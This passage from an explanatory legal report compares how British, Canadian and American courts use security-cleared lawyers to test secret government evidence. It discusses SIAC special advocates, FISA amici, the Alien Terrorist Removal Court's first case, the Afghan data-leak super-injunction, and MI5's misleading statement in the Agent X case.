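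The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2012) recommended that the 2013 Act remove these distinctions by guaranteeing every excluded party a gist sufficient for effective instructions. Parliament did not adopt the recommendation, and the courts have generally not required that much disclosure in claims under the Act, where the excluded person is usually the one suing. The 2025 change to rule 82.11 concerned the advocate's communications and did not change how much must be disclosed.

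### Canada's version

Canada guarantees some minimum protection in deportation cases. Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan citizen living in Montreal, faced removal under a security certificate, in which ministers declare a non-citizen to be a danger. A Federal Court judge then reviews the certificate. In Charkaoui's case, the judge alone tested the secret evidence and had no power to investigate it.

In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that a conscientious judge could not make up for the person not knowing the allegations, since that person could not correct errors or point out what was missing. The state therefore had to give the person the necessary information or find "a substantial substitute" for it. The court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and the new statute introduced special advocates in 2008.

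Canada's statute restricts special advocates much as the British rules do. Once an advocate has received the secret file, she needs a judge's permission to discuss the case with the person concerned. Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee arrested in Ottawa in 2002, argued that this restriction, among other defects, made the scheme unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in *Canada v Harkat* (2014), but told judges to apply it generously. It held that the person must always receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure, enough to instruct his own lawyers and to give the special advocates useful information. If a minister cannot safely disclose that much, the minister must withdraw the evidence, even if the certificate then fails. The court also said that judges should refuse a request to communicate only when the minister has shown a real rather than speculative risk of harm.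 The British rules have no similar presumption in favour of contact, so K.'s advocate would have had a better chance of sending her question about the spring in Canada.

Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee let its cleared lawyers consult the excluded person's own lawyers, so secrets can be protected without a near-total ban on contact.

The two countries also differ in what the advocate may read. In Britain the government first decides which closed material is relevant, and in some cases it has blacked out passages even in the advocate's copy, leaving the judge to check that they were irrelevant. In Canada, the Supreme Court's second *Charkaoui* ruling, in 2008, required the intelligence service to keep its original notes and to give the reviewing judge everything it held on the person named in the certificate, whether or not the ministers relied on it. Canada's Parliament narrowed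 the advocates' access in 2015, and a judge may now excuse the minister from giving them information that would not help the person to understand the case.

A fuller file helps an advocate find contradictions among the government's own records. It would not have helped K., because the government had no record of his hospital stay. He needed to be told the date, or to be asked a question broad enough for him to mention the stay.

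In *A and Others*, the European Court examined the cases of nine men whose special advocates all worked under the same rules. The five who lost differed from the four who won in how much the government had told them. Nobody can warn the target of a strike beforehand, so a cleared challenger would have to look for the equivalent of K.'s discharge letter without the target's help.

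## How do the American versions differ?

K., the invented garage owner, at least knew that the Home Secretary wanted to deport him. People whom the United States watches as suspected spies or terrorists usually never learn that a court considered their case. The judge normally hears only from the government, but can appoint an amicus curiae, a security-cleared outsider who advises the court and represents nobody. The United States also has a deportation court, created by Congress in 1996, whose statute provides for something much closer to a special advocate. That court received its first case in July 2026.

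### Surveillance hearings with one side

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. The Act created the FISA court, and the Chief Justice picks its judges from the federal trial courts. Goitein (2026), who directs national security work at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that for most surveillance inside the country, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, being an "agent" must involve possible crimes such as espionage or terrorism.

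Suppose K. ran his garage in Ohio as a permanent resident, and the FBI wanted to tap his phone because of the informant's report about the café. Justice Department lawyers would take the application to a single judge in secret. The judge could question them and demand more evidence, but nobody would be there to suggest that the informant had picked out the wrong man. In an emergency, the Attorney General could let the tap begin immediately and apply to the court within seven days. The government could appeal a refusal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, but K. could not appeal an approval because he would not know about it.

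Police also get search warrants without telling the suspect, but a search often leads to a trial, where the defence can challenge the warrant. Intelligence surveillance seldom leads to a trial.

The court has even less to do with individual targets under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 to cover foreigners abroad. The programme also collects Americans' messages whenever they write to one of those targets. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, and the court reviews the certifications and the general procedures. It does not approve the targets, who numbered 291,824 in 2024 by the official count Goitein cites. An amicus in a Section 702 review can therefore argue about the rules for choosing targets, but not about whether a particular person should be one. Someone challenging an automated targeting system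 might need to make both arguments, though FISA does not cover decisions to use force.

### Why Congress chose an adviser

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the FISA court had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The judges who approved it had heard only the government's reading of the statute. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing both sides, held that the statute did not allow the programme.

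Reformers wanted a permanent privacy advocate with a right to oppose the government. Judge John Bates, a former head of the FISA court, wrote to Congress on the judiciary's behalf in January 2014 to argue against the idea. He said an advocate would slow routine cases and help little with the facts, because the advocate could not speak to the target or investigate independently. He preferred to let judges call on an outsider when they thought they needed one.

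Bates's first objection also applies to British special advocates, but they can still find flaws in a case by reading the papers alone, so he probably underestimated what a challenger could do without the target's help. Congress mostly followed the judges' preference in the USA FREEDOM Act, which became law in June 2015.

### When the court appoints an amicus

The amicus provision, section 1803(i) of Title 50 of the US Code, requires the presiding judges of the FISA court and the Court of Review to keep a list of at least five people who are eligible for access to classified information. Those listed may be experts in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field.

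A judge must appoint someone from the list if an application "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment is not appropriate. In any other case the judge may appoint an amicus. The judge may also bring in a technical expert, or allow an outside organisation to file a brief.

The FBI's application to tap K.'s phone would probably not qualify for the presumption. Whether an informant is lying matters a great deal to K., but it is a question of fact, and the law on informants is well settled. The judge could appoint an amicus anyway, but would have little reason to in a case that looks routine. The applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, were later found to contain serious errors, and no amicus had taken part in them.

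The judge also has to recognise a new legal question after hearing only one side. The court's rules require the government to point out novel issues, but the government benefits if nobody opposes its position. In Britain, the appointment of a special advocate does not depend on a judge noticing that the case is unusual.

### What the amicus may see and do

An amicus may see the application and any precedents or other material that the judge considers relevant to the task. Access to classified material must also be consistent with national security, and the government can withhold legally privileged material. The statute leaves the amount of access to the judge, who could give an amicus as much as a British special advocate receives.

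Under the statute, the amicus is to provide, "as appropriate", legal arguments that protect privacy and civil liberties, information about intelligence collection or communications technology, or help on any other relevant matter. The amicus does not represent K. and, unlike a special advocate, may conclude that the government is right and tell the judge so.

An amicus who loses the argument cannot appeal. The statute does require the FISA court, after issuing its order, to send a legal question to the Court of Review if it decides that the question needs a uniform answer or that a review would serve the interests of justice. The Court of Review can in turn send a question to the Supreme Court, which may appoint an amicus to help with it. But the judge who has just ruled for the government decides whether a higher court should check the ruling, and can reject an amicus's suggestion to refer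 it.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts must publish yearly counts of applications, amicus appointments, and occasions when a judge found an appointment inappropriate. Since 2015 the courts have appointed only a handful of amici a year, while applications have ranged from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The two numbers are hard to compare, because most applications raise no new law and one amicus may work on a ruling that governs thousands of targets. But they show that almost all individual applications proceed without an outside challenger.

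### The 2024 amendments

Congress changed the arrangement in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which also renewed Section 702. The amended law requires the FISA court to appoint an amicus for its yearly Section 702 review, whether or not the review raises anything new, unless the judge decides that an appointment would be inappropriate or would cause undue delay. As far as practicable, the amicus should know about both civil liberties and intelligence collection, and should address only the issues the court has identified.

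Goitein told the senators that RISAA had made a weak system worse. She objected to the limit on what amici may address and argued that the new criteria favour former government personnel. An outsider is most useful for spotting what the judge and the government have both missed, but an amicus confined to the judge's questions may not be free to raise it. Experience of intelligence collection is also hard to get without working for the government.

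The government's side has a reasonable answer on both points. Section 702 procedures are long and technical, and someone who has never seen the collection systems may need weeks to learn how they work. The judge also has to review the certifications by a deadline, and may want help with two difficult questions rather than a brief on twenty. But the judge could limit delay by setting page limits and due dates. The statute instead restricts the subject matter, which does more to prevent surprises than to prevent delay.

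RISAA also dealt with the gap that K.'s case exposes. If an application for electronic surveillance targets a citizen or permanent resident, lawyers designated by the court's presiding judge must now review it. They give the judge a written analysis of whether the evidence is sufficient and where the application is weak. They may recommend that the judge refuse the application or ask the government for more information.

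A reviewer of this kind could ask whether K.'s informant had been wrong before. She would still work for the judge and have no duty to argue K.'s side, and she could not appeal. But she may be a more useful model than the amicus for an approver deciding whether to allow a strike, because she examines the evidence about a named person before the judge decides.

### The law in December 2026

Surveillance under Section 702 did not end when the provision expired in June 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders allow the agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

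The amicus provision is still in force because it is in Title I of FISA, while Section 702 is in Title VII. The court can still appoint amici in other cases, and it continues to supervise the surveillance that remains. But the new presumption for yearly reviews will have little practical effect unless Congress renews Section 702 and the government submits new certifications.

In November the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pressing for a renewal before the new Congress took over. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewal without major reforms. Their best-known demand is that analysts get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. A judge would then have to approve these searches, but would probably still hear only the government's side. Changing that would require reforming the amicus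 provision, which Goitein also wants.

The Senate already voted for such a reform in May 2020, when it approved, by 77 votes to 19, an amendment from Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy. The amendment extended the presumption to more kinds of case, including sensitive investigations of political candidates, religious organisations and the news media. Amici would have had fuller access to the government's material and could have asked the court to send a question to the Court of Review, though the judges would still have decided whether to hold a review. The Justice Department opposed the amended bill, saying it would burden national security investigations, and the bill never became law.

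### A court for removing "alien terrorists"

Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in the same year that the European Court of Human Rights decided *Chahal*, and to address a similar problem. The government wanted to deport foreign nationals as terrorists without revealing classified evidence in an ordinary immigration hearing. Vladeck, in *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, describes the court as largely modelled on the FISA court. The removal court's five judges come from the ordinary federal trial courts. It had nothing to decide for thirty years, until it issued its first order on 16 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026).

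A case begins much like a FISA application. The Attorney General approves it, and one judge reads it in secret and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the person is an "alien terrorist", as immigration law defines the term. If the judge accepts the application, a public hearing follows, in which the government must show that the person is more likely than not an alien terrorist. The person takes part with a lawyer but does not see the classified evidence.

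Other parts of the scheme also favour the government. The person cannot have evidence that officials obtained illegally excluded, and the judges cannot grant asylum, as Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) explains. The Attorney General decides whether the person would face torture after removal, although the European judges in *Chahal* had insisted on independent scrutiny of that risk.

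The statute is stricter about the government's summary of the secret evidence. The government must write an unclassified summary, and the judge may approve it only if it is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If the judge rejects it, the government has fifteen days to improve it. If the judge rejects the second version too, the case normally ends.

K.'s gist, which mentioned only a payment in the spring, might well fail that test, although SIAC could accept it. The American judge could let the case continue without an adequate summary only after finding that K.'s presence in the country would likely cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury, and that giving him the summary would likely do the same.

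If the judge makes both findings against a lawful permanent resident, the statute requires the court to designate a special attorney from a panel of cleared lawyers. This attorney reviews the classified information on the resident's behalf and challenges "the veracity of the evidence" in a closed session. An appeals court also reviews the result automatically unless the resident waives the review. People without permanent residence do not get a special attorney, although the case against them can also continue without a summary.

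The special attorney may not reveal the evidence to the resident or to any other lawyer acting for the resident. Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, puts the minimum prison sentence for telling the client at ten years. The statute forbids disclosure but not contact. If the court's rules did not add a ban on contact, K.'s special attorney could ask him to list everything he did that spring without first showing the question to the government, and he might mention the hospital. She would have to be very sure that the question revealed nothing, since she would be relying on her own judgment and risking ten years in prison. British advocates have to ask permission, but once they have it they know the question is safe.

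| Role | Acts for | Main subject | Contact with the person concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British special advocate | The excluded person's interests | Facts, law and secrecy | Needs permission after receiving the closed material |
| FISA court amicus | The judge | Law and technology | None |
| Lawyer reviewing FISA applications under RISAA | The judge | Evidence against a citizen or permanent resident | None |
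| Special attorney in the removal court | The permanent resident | Whether the classified evidence is true | No ban in the statute, but must not reveal the evidence |

### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

The first person to face the court was Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan and lawful permanent resident who lived in Fort Worth, Texas. The government applied to remove her on 15 July, and the FBI arrested her on 28 July. Her son and son-in-law had already pleaded guilty over a foiled plan, inspired by the Islamic State group, for a mass shooting on Election Day 2024. The government alleged that she had pledged loyalty to the group, supported the plot and tried to indoctrinate her children, but it did not charge her with a crime.

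At the first hearing, on 30 July, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen had to ask the government's lawyer three times to explain the allegations before he read out the unclassified summary. The accused woman's lawyers, from the federal public defender's office, said the summary was only a few paragraphs long. Beck, who was in the courtroom, reports that the government offered them 177 pages of other material but had indicated that it would not share the classified evidence. One of the two lawyers already had a security clearance, and the other was waiting for one.

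The government's lawyer referred the judge to the part of the statute that allows a hearing to continue without a summary. He may have meant that a cleared lawyer has no right to the evidence until a summary has failed. The statute gives this reading some support because it introduces special attorneys only at that stage. Ericksen took a broader view and said that cleared counsel had a right to see classified material. She would presume that the defenders could see it unless the government gave her a "pretty strong reason" to decide otherwise.

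Chief Judge Ericksen planned to borrow from the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs secret evidence in American criminal trials. Under that Act, a defendant's own lawyers can get clearance to read classified material that they may not share with the defendant. *Message from Chief Judge Joan N. Ericksen* (Ericksen, 2026) likewise describes a permanent resident's publicly funded lawyer as having clearance to review classified information. The 1996 statute, like the British rules, keeps the lawyer who reads the secret evidence apart from the resident's other lawyers. Ericksen's approach would have given both jobs to the same lawyer, so the lawyer who knew the date of an alleged meeting would also have taken the client's account of where she had been.

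The defenders did not get the evidence. In a motion described in Law&Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026), they complained that the government refused to provide it "absent an order from the Court". They relied on the statutory right to a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Without the evidence, they wrote, they would have to argue for her release "completely blind".

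Ericksen postponed the release hearing on 10 August. She ordered the government to list each classified item and explain why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security, as reported in NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S*. This is harder than asserting that a whole file is secret, and a cleared challenger in another setting could use the same rule.

The unclassified allegations already included a claim that a challenger could contest. The Justice Department said that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell the family house, a sale that prosecutors linked to raising money for the attack. NOTUS found from property records that the house had not been sold. In the earlier criminal case, defence lawyers had argued that the FBI's claim about the sale came from the son-in-law's messages to a supposed Islamic State recruiter, and that he later admitted the statements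 were false. A contract can exist without a completed sale, so this does not disprove the allegation. But nobody on her side could check whether the classified file held separate evidence of the contract or only repeated the messages.

The release hearing would have been difficult even with a lawyer who had read the file. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026) confirmed on 17 August that a permanent resident must show she is unlikely to flee and will not endanger national security or anyone's safety. Haji Zada therefore had to prove that she was not dangerous without knowing why the government thought she was. Ericksen also could not identify a federal agency with legal power to supervise Haji Zada if she were released, and asked both sides to look for one. Ericksen set the hearing for 27 August and left the constitutional challenges for later.

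Haji Zada stayed in jail while the lawyers argued over access, so the delay did the government little harm. A rule for decisions about force could instead forbid a strike until the challenger had read the inputs, which would give the agency holding them a reason to hand them over quickly. The removal court's statute has no such rule for detention, and it does not deal with force.

The release hearing never took place. On 20 August Haji Zada gave up her right to challenge the case and accepted the label "alien terrorist", and Ericksen ordered her removal the same day. On 11 September the Justice Department announced her deportation to Afghanistan and said she had chosen to leave rather than continue litigating, according to CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* (2026). Her lawyers, who had never been allowed to review the evidence, told NPR's *Alien Terrorist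 Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026) that she did not endorse the court's legitimacy by consenting.

Observers disagree about whether the court is better than current immigration proceedings. Dawgert (2026), in *How the ATRC Could Be Good for the U.S. Immigration System*, accepts that it raises due process concerns but argues that it could be more legitimate. It offers an independent federal judge and a chance of cleared counsel. Human Rights Watch points out that US courts have repeatedly found secret evidence in deportation cases unconstitutional, and it wants the appeals courts to settle the matter. Haji Zada's lawyers expect them to strike the court down. But Haji Zada conceded, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General submits first case ever to Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), so the constitutional challenge will have to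 wait for another case.

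## Do cleared outsiders change what is decided?

Nazira Haji Zada accepted deportation before any lawyer on her side had read the secret evidence, so nobody can say whether reading it would have helped her. A cleared lawyer who reads the file may persuade the government to disclose more of it. K.'s advocate, for example, might persuade it to tell him the date of the alleged meeting in the café. The lawyer's arguments may also change the judges' decision. Officials who expect a challenge may prepare more carefully, perhaps by checking the informant's story before they rely on it.

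These effects are hard to measure because there are few similar cases without a cleared lawyer. The rules in SIAC and under the 2013 Act require an advocate before the government can rely on closed material, so we would learn little about the advocates' effect from even a full count of the appeals SIAC allows. The FISA court decides most applications without an amicus, but its judges tend to appoint one when a case raises new law, and the government might have had more trouble with those cases even without an amicus.

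### Moving material into the open

The easiest effect of cleared outsiders to see is on disclosure. In the High Court case *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), a witness challenged the chair of a public inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces. The judge praised the "diligence and careful work" of the Afghan families' special advocates, who had agreed all the interim issues with the chair. Their agreement turned some of the closed material into an open gist, which the witness could use in his claim. The judge still had to rule on the rest of the closed material, and thought the public interest in keeping it secret was extremely high.

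Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* reports that a special advocate in *Al-Libi v Home Office* successfully used closed papers from a different case in hearings about disclosure. The claimant's open representatives could not have done that.

The government might have disclosed some of this material without being pressed. The amount disclosed is also a poor guide to its value, because K. would gain more from one date than from a hundred pages about the banned group.

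### The Afghan data leak

In early 2022 someone working for the British government mistakenly released the personal details of more than 33,000 people who had applied to move to Britain from Afghanistan, generally because they had worked for or with the British. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. It feared that the Taliban would look for the rest and kill people named in it, so it asked the High Court to ban any reporting of the leak. On 1 September a judge went further than the ministry had asked and granted a super-injunction, which also bans people from revealing that the injunction exists. The court published none of its judgments in the case until July 2025.

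At first nobody opposed the order. The two media organisations that knew about the leak had agreed not to report it. No party had been excluded, so the 2013 Act did not allow for a special advocate. Mr Justice Chamberlain, the former special advocate who wrote about the missing alibi, took over the case that autumn. He asked the Attorney General to appoint an advocate to the court, a neutral lawyer who makes arguments the judge would otherwise not hear.

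Tom Forster KC took the role. Chamberlain recorded in *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown* (2025) that Forster accepted there was a strong case for hiding the leak itself, but argued that the press and Parliament should at least know that an injunction existed. Other journalists could then have contested the injunction, and MPs could have put pressure on ministers. Chamberlain refused because courts were already holding closed hearings in other Afghan relocation cases, and he thought observers might connect those hearings to the injunction.

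In January 2024 two media organisations became defendants, and Forster and a colleague, Paul Mertens, became special advocates. They listed the closed material they thought the ministry could safely disclose to the media. They and the ministry's lawyers settled every point except one, which the judge decided in the ministry's favour (Chamberlain, 2025, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited & Ors*).

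Chamberlain kept the injunction in place that February but was no longer satisfied with written evidence. At a two-day hearing in the spring, the media's barrister questioned Natalie Moore, who ran the ministry's Afghan resettlement directorate, in private, and Forster questioned her in closed session. On 21 May Chamberlain decided to lift the injunction. He explained in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025) that ministers were committing several billion pounds without public debate, while about 80,000 people put at risk by the leak would get no help beyond a warning. He also saw a significant possibility that the Taliban already knew about the data. If they did, secrecy might be preventing people from going into hiding.

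Forster's questions to Moore remain secret, and the judge relied partly on closed evidence, so the advocates may have influenced him in ways the public cannot see. But the journalists supplied the two facts he gave particular weight. Afghan applicants had discussed the leak widely in WhatsApp groups, and one person had warned five applicants in Afghanistan who, that person said, would have told at least 65 families. A special advocate would have struggled to find either fact in government files.

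The ministry appealed, and in June the Court of Appeal restored the injunction in full. In *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025), Vos, Singh and Warby held that Chamberlain had failed to compare the consequences of lifting the injunction with those of keeping it. He had worried that the Taliban might already know about the leak, but lifting the injunction would make it virtually certain that they found out. Any public campaign to help the 80,000 could begin only after the danger to them had grown.

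The special advocates had also suggested, as a fallback, that the court could keep the injunction in a modified form if the 21 days Chamberlain had allowed for warning people were too short. The appeal judges held that the question did not arise. They also kept the ban on mentioning the injunction. The ministry thought it unlikely that mentioning it would increase the risk, putting the chance at 25 to 35 per cent, but the judges considered that too high to ignore when lives were at stake.

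Secrecy lasted another year, until the government received a review it had commissioned from Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had played no part in the earlier decisions. Rimmer concluded that the dataset was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", because so much other data was already available. According to a press summary of the High Court's *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), this fundamentally undermined the evidence on which both courts had relied. Chamberlain (2026) noted in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* that the special advocates argued on 1 July 2025 for lifting the super-injunction, three days before the ministry applied to do so. The super-injunction ended at noon on 15 July, though the court still restricts publication of the personal data.

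Chamberlain had written in his 2024 judgment that nobody disputed that news of the leak would create a real risk to life. The published arguments were about whether the Taliban already knew, how many people Britain could move, and what publicity might achieve. All of them depended on the assumption that this risk was real, which Rimmer's review undermined. The original assessment may have been sounder when officials made it, since everyone at the appeal agreed that the data would become less useful to the Taliban over time. Still, cleared lawyers had been involved for nearly two years, and only a fresh assessment of the intelligence ended the case. Someone challenging an automated recommendation might likewise need the power to order a second assessment, although the courts in this case were not considering the use of force.

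A closed hearing on 7 July 2025 also left some Afghans without effective representation. The government had decided to end a relocation scheme and the injunction together, and neither it nor the media still wanted secrecy. Special advocates for individual Afghans asked the judge to let those people's open representatives know about the leak first, so they could respond. Chamberlain (2025) refused in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and others*. He thought a challenge to Rimmer's conclusions had almost no chance of success, and that the advocates, who could not take instructions, could contribute little without a long delay.

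### The FBI's searches

The FISA court's October 2018 ruling is better evidence that an outsider's proposal can become a rule. It concerned the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702, the programme aimed at foreigners abroad. FBI staff could search those messages for an American's name only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the case in *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019). By its account, the court extended its own deadline in April 2018 so that amici could take part. It then approved most of the government's procedures but found two faults in the FBI's. The FBI did not record which searches concerned Americans, although a new statute required it to. Its staff had also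 run searches that failed the legal standard, some of them covering large numbers of people.

The amici proposed that before reading the results of a search for an American, FBI staff should write down why the search met the standard. The court indicated that this would deal with the improper searches. The government appealed. In July 2019 the Court of Review, which also heard from amici, agreed that the FBI had to identify searches for Americans in its records. It did not decide whether the improper searches made the procedures unlawful, because the FBI already had to rewrite them. That September the FISA court approved the new version, which included the written justification the amici had proposed.

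A judge might have found the same faults without the amici, since the court usually learns of improper searches from the government's own reports. The amici's clearest contribution was the remedy. They also helped the court examine restrictions on collecting messages that merely mention a target. The judges held that the restrictions applied to more than one kind of collection, but that nothing the government was then doing violated them.

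The emptywheel blog post *How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform* allows a rough comparison with earlier years. In 2015 an amicus, Amy Jeffress, questioned how the searches worked, and the court made minimal changes. In 2017 it approved wider searches without appointing an amicus. The government fared worse in 2018, when amici took part, but by then Congress had also passed the requirement to record searches for Americans. Given how little changed in 2015, having an amicus was clearly not enough by itself.

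### Apple and the secret notice

In February 2025, newspapers reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order requiring a company to be able to provide certain data to the authorities. The notice reportedly required Apple to keep access to its customers' data in unencrypted form. Apple went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by British public bodies. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals later brought their own claim. The Home Secretary would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed.

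*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) describes how the tribunal heard the argument about secrecy on 17 September 2026. Everyone attended the open part. The campaign groups had to leave before the private part, and Apple had to leave before the closed part. Jason Beer KC argued for whoever was absent. He was counsel to the tribunal, a lawyer whom the tribunal itself instructs to assist it.

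On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that the notice existed. The government lost even though the tribunal had said, in an earlier ruling in the dispute, that it must accept the Home Secretary's view of national security unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hold the main hearing in the first half of 2027.

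The government's evidence was weak, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains. A Home Office witness said that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice. But *The Times* had reported that Home Office sources confirmed it, and the US Director of National Intelligence had announced online that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The government said it had investigated the newspaper reports and identified no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the tribunal had done any harm by naming Apple in April 2025.

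Apple and the campaign groups could make most of these points themselves, because the press reports and the American statements were public. Apple also attended the private part. Beer was the government's only opponent in the closed part, and his arguments there remain secret. The tribunal might have reached the same result without him, but it would have tested the government's most sensitive evidence after hearing only one side.

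### Do officials prepare more carefully?

The evidence on whether cleared outsiders change decisions is mostly circumstantial. In September 2018, while the FISA court was still considering the government's procedures, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center submitted revised ones. By the time the court ruled, all three agencies had to write down the reason for a search, as the amici wanted the FBI to do. The agencies may have added this rule because they expected criticism, or they may have already planned it.

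In the Afghan case, the ministry produced fuller evidence after the judge and the journalists asked for it. By the spring 2024 hearing, Moore had made six witness statements, and the latest three responded to the judge's directions and to topics the media had raised. But answering a challenge is different from taking more care at the start because someone will check.

The Apple case suggests the opposite. The Home Secretary knew she would face opposition in all three parts of the hearing, but relied on a witness statement prepared for a hearing about a year and a half earlier.

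An agency that introduced challengers for decisions about force could test their effect by telling only some of its analysts that a challenger would read their work, then comparing the quality of the two groups' files. Courts cannot run that experiment because they have to give everyone in the same position the same protection.

### Can neutral counsel do the job?

Beer argued for the excluded parties in *Apple*, but he worked for the tribunal. Families affected by the Omagh bombing wanted lawyers with a different duty. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry is investigating whether British authorities could have prevented the car bomb that killed 29 people and two unborn children in Northern Ireland on 15 August 1998. Some of the evidence concerns intelligence that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is said to have gathered by monitoring phones and vehicles. One barrister told the chairman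 that "large, key parts of this process are likely to be in closed".

In open hearings, the families' lawyers could suggest questions to counsel to the inquiry and ask the chairman for permission to put their own, but they expected to be shut out of the closed hearings. All but one of the groups of families therefore asked for special advocates to contest how much had to be secret and then represent the families when the inquiry heard the secret evidence. Two special advocates had already done similar work in the court case that preceded the inquiry.

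The Northern Ireland Secretary answered that the Inquiries Act 2005 gave no power to bring in special advocates, and that the inquiry did not need them anyway. The chairman heard two days of argument in July 2025. He explained in the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates* that he could not appoint them himself and could only invite a law officer to do so. He would first have to be satisfied that the Act permitted them and that an appointment was appropriate. Both sides can find support in the Act, which lets the chairman set the procedure but requires him to act fairly and avoid unnecessary cost.

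The case for relying on neutral counsel alone is stronger in an inquiry than in a trial, because an inquiry does not have to decide between a claimant and a defendant, and its counsel can follow any lead. Adding special advocates would also mean paying more lawyers to read a very large file. The Omagh inquiry holds about 400,000 pages in its open system alone. But counsel to an inquiry has to be fair to everyone, including the officials whose conduct is in question. A special advocate could keep pressing one possibility, such as a missed warning, after neutral counsel had moved on.

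The Afghan case offers a partial comparison because Forster did both jobs. As the neutral advocate, he told Chamberlain that the procedure was, in practice, the same as under the 2013 Act. Chamberlain had specifically asked him to address the harm that the injunction might cause and to test the government's evidence, including its secret evidence. Beer likewise was to support the excluded parties. Both men were formally neutral but had clear instructions to argue against the government, and a lawyer asked only to "assist" might have done much less.

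The difference between a special advocate and a lawyer who works for the tribunal matters more once the decision has gone against the excluded person. Forster and Mertens, acting as special advocates, put forward their own fallback proposal in the Court of Appeal. A lawyer who works for a tribunal is badly placed to attack its ruling in a higher court. A challenger who worked for the approver would have much the same difficulty taking an objection to the approver's superiors.

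## What happens when the government's evidence is false or incomplete?

A cleared lawyer usually works from papers that the government has gathered and handed over. If an official leaves out a document or writes something untrue, the lawyer, the judge and the appeal court may all read the same faulty file without noticing the problem.

Suppose the informant in K.'s case had once picked out the wrong man, and his handler never recorded it. K.'s advocate asks whether the informant has ever been wrong. The intelligence officer giving evidence has read the file, which mentions no mistakes, and honestly answers no. K. is now worse off than if the advocate had never asked, because the judge will think somebody has tested the informant's record.

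The law's main protection against false or incomplete evidence is the duty of candour, which requires the government to tell a court the whole relevant truth, including what hurts its own case. Singh (2025), giving judgment for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, repeated an earlier description of it as a "self-policing duty". An official can breach it by staying silent as well as by saying something false. Singh thought the duty mattered even more in closed cases, where the person best placed to notice a mistake never sees the evidence. In the case before him, MI5 had misled almost everyone responsible for checking it.

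### MI5 and Agent X

In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, whom the courts call X, who was also an MI5 informant. MI5's head of communications, known as Officer 2, phoned De Simone and told him that X worked for the agency, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a story. They spoke repeatedly, once for 45 minutes. De Simone kept notes and recorded at least one call.

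By late 2021 the BBC was planning a programme alleging that X had abused two partners and had tried to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. The BBC intended to name him, so the Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction. In January 2022 an MI5 deputy director called Witness A signed a statement supporting the application. It said that in the June 2020 conversations MI5 had "neither confirmed nor denied" that X was an informant. Witness A had not taken part in those conversations.

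*HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) explains why it mattered whether MI5 had told the BBC that X was an informant. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who heard the injunction claim, had to decide whether saying so openly, without naming X, would damage national security. MI5 could hardly argue that it would if it had already told the BBC. Chamberlain made a declaration under the 2013 Act partly because he believed that MI5 had kept the secret throughout. That April he banned the BBC from identifying X but let it report the rest of the story.

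The government's barrister later argued that the decision to grant the injunction had not depended on the false statement. The judges accepted this "as far as it goes", and the BBC has not asked the court to lift the ban on naming X. But the statement did affect how much of the case the BBC and its lawyers were allowed to see.

### What the special advocates could have caught

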